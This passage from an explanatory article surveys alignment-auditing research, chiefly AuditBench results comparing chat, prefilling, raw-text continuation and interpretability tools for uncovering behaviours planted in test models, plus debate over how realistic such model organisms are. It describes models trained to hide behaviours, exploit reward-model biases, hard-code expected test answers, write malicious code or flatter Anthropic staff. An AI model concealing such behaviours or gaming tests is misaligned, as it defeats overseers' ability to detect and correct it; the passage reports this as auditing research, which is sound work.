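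The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, or 896 in total. Some generic guesses, such as flattery, would be right for a few models without investigation, so the differences between tools matter more than the success rates.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
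|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

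The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals: the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models with document training and the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the same concealment training, they changed it by less than one percentage point. With the stricter concealment training, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

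The best example of a tool helping comes from tests on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about regulation and government raised that to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. However, prefilling and raw text continuation, each used with the helper, both reached 15. The researchers had also tuned their tools on this model, so it is not an independent test.

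Outsiders can repeat much of this work. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, training data and agent, along with versions of the models built on Qwen 3 14B, which need far less memory. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeats the training pipeline for four of the behaviours. But the published success rates apply only to the Llama versions, and the auditor is a closed commercial model.

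### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three likely reasons for it.

Some tools produce too much noise for an agent to use directly. The SAE tool collected the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts, which would give 250,000 feature labels if each prompt had 100 tokens. The researchers had to filter these heavily before giving them to an agent. Noise can also distract an agent from more useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The agents with summaries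 found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did more harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those confessions.

Agents also made poor choices about where to look. They never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefilling, they often started the reply with words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by trying 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, which is why the same methods did much better with it.

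In other cases, the agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote code that passed a programming problem's tests by storing the expected answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

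A person using these tools could make the same mistakes. Before reading any output, it helps to decide how many prompts to try and to set aside some time for questions that did not come from the tool.

The Jacobian lens paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares three readouts while keeping everything else the same. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 investigated claims about six transcripts using the Jacobian lens, an SAE or an NLA. The lens did slightly better than the SAE overall. It did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and much worse on the other two. In one of those two, Claude answered an English message in Russian, and the agents had to judge whether it already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The NLA descriptions indicated that it did. The lens showed no Russian words that early, so the agent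 using it answered no. Agents with the lens scored 6.0 on that transcript, compared with 9.9 for those with the NLA.

These transcripts had no planted answer. The researchers took the claims they counted as correct from earlier NLA results, which gave the NLA an advantage, and a lens reading that contradicted a mistaken NLA description would have lost points. Every agent also had one of the three tools, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent would do without one.

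The same researchers also applied the lens to two models with planted behaviours. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. These clues are promising, but they are easier to recognise when the answer is already known, and two examples are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The dispute over realism

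Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that tools can read even in unrelated text, so a tool may do well on a test model because the training made the secret unusually easy to detect. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations for an earlier draft of their paper, and the tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the secret words. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data as secret data.

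Defenders of such tests usually point out that researchers can make the training more varied and the targets harder. Lens and SAE readings still helped on ordinary prompts after Cywiński and colleagues added the unrelated data, so the readings' earlier success did not come entirely from narrow training. In AuditBench's harder test, which used stricter concealment training, the tools that read or change activations stopped helping on average.

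In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 test models from two open models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were harmless, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. A model that recommends Italian food in 80% of its answers about meals is probably easier to catch than one that does so in 20%. The researchers therefore adjusted the training so that most versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates.

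They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the different versions. In most cases, some versions were much easier to read than others. One training method, meant to be more realistic, changed part of the preference data from OLMo's original chat training, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. These versions were often the hardest to read of the seven trained types. Models that learned the behaviour by imitating another test model's replies were generally much harder still. No other training method produced versions that were consistently easier or harder to read across behaviours, tools and models.

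The study used very small models, so these differences may not be the same size in larger ones. But it shows that a tool's success on one set of test models may depend as much on how researchers made the models as on the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how real problems develop.

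Unrealistic training can also make black-box methods look more effective than they are. AuditBench's document-trained models each learned from 40,000 documents about the planted behaviour, so they unsurprisingly reveal it when asked to continue raw text. With the helper model, that method succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the milder concealment training. On models trained with example conversations and the stricter concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Part of the lead that black-box methods have over internal readings in AuditBench may therefore also come from the training.

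A planted behaviour also usually has a short description, because someone had to write one to create the training data. The model that exploits reward-model biases was trained on an invented paper about them, which gave the NLA familiar phrases to repeat. A problem that arises by accident may have no such description and may be spread more widely through the model's activations.

### When an audit finds nothing

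How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Suppose that 1 in 10 models of some kind hides a harmful behaviour, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 87% of hidden behaviours, as the best method nearly did on AuditBench's easiest models, then after a failed search the chance that the model hides something is

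(0.10 × 0.13) / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.90) ≈ 1.4%

If the method finds only 22%, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance is still 8%, barely lower than before the search. Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the true rate for an ordinary model.

AuditBench doesn't measure how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a normal model, because all 56 of its models had one and the agent always made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove quirks that the test models inherited from Llama, so an agent could report a real problem and be marked wrong. A user who audits a fine-tuned model can run the same audit on the original model and see which findings appear in both.

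A failed search is better evidence against some behaviours than others. Flattery and self-promotion show up in ordinary replies, and AuditBench's agent reliably found them just by chatting. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. Once the agent could make the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the milder concealment training. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent learned whom to impersonate.
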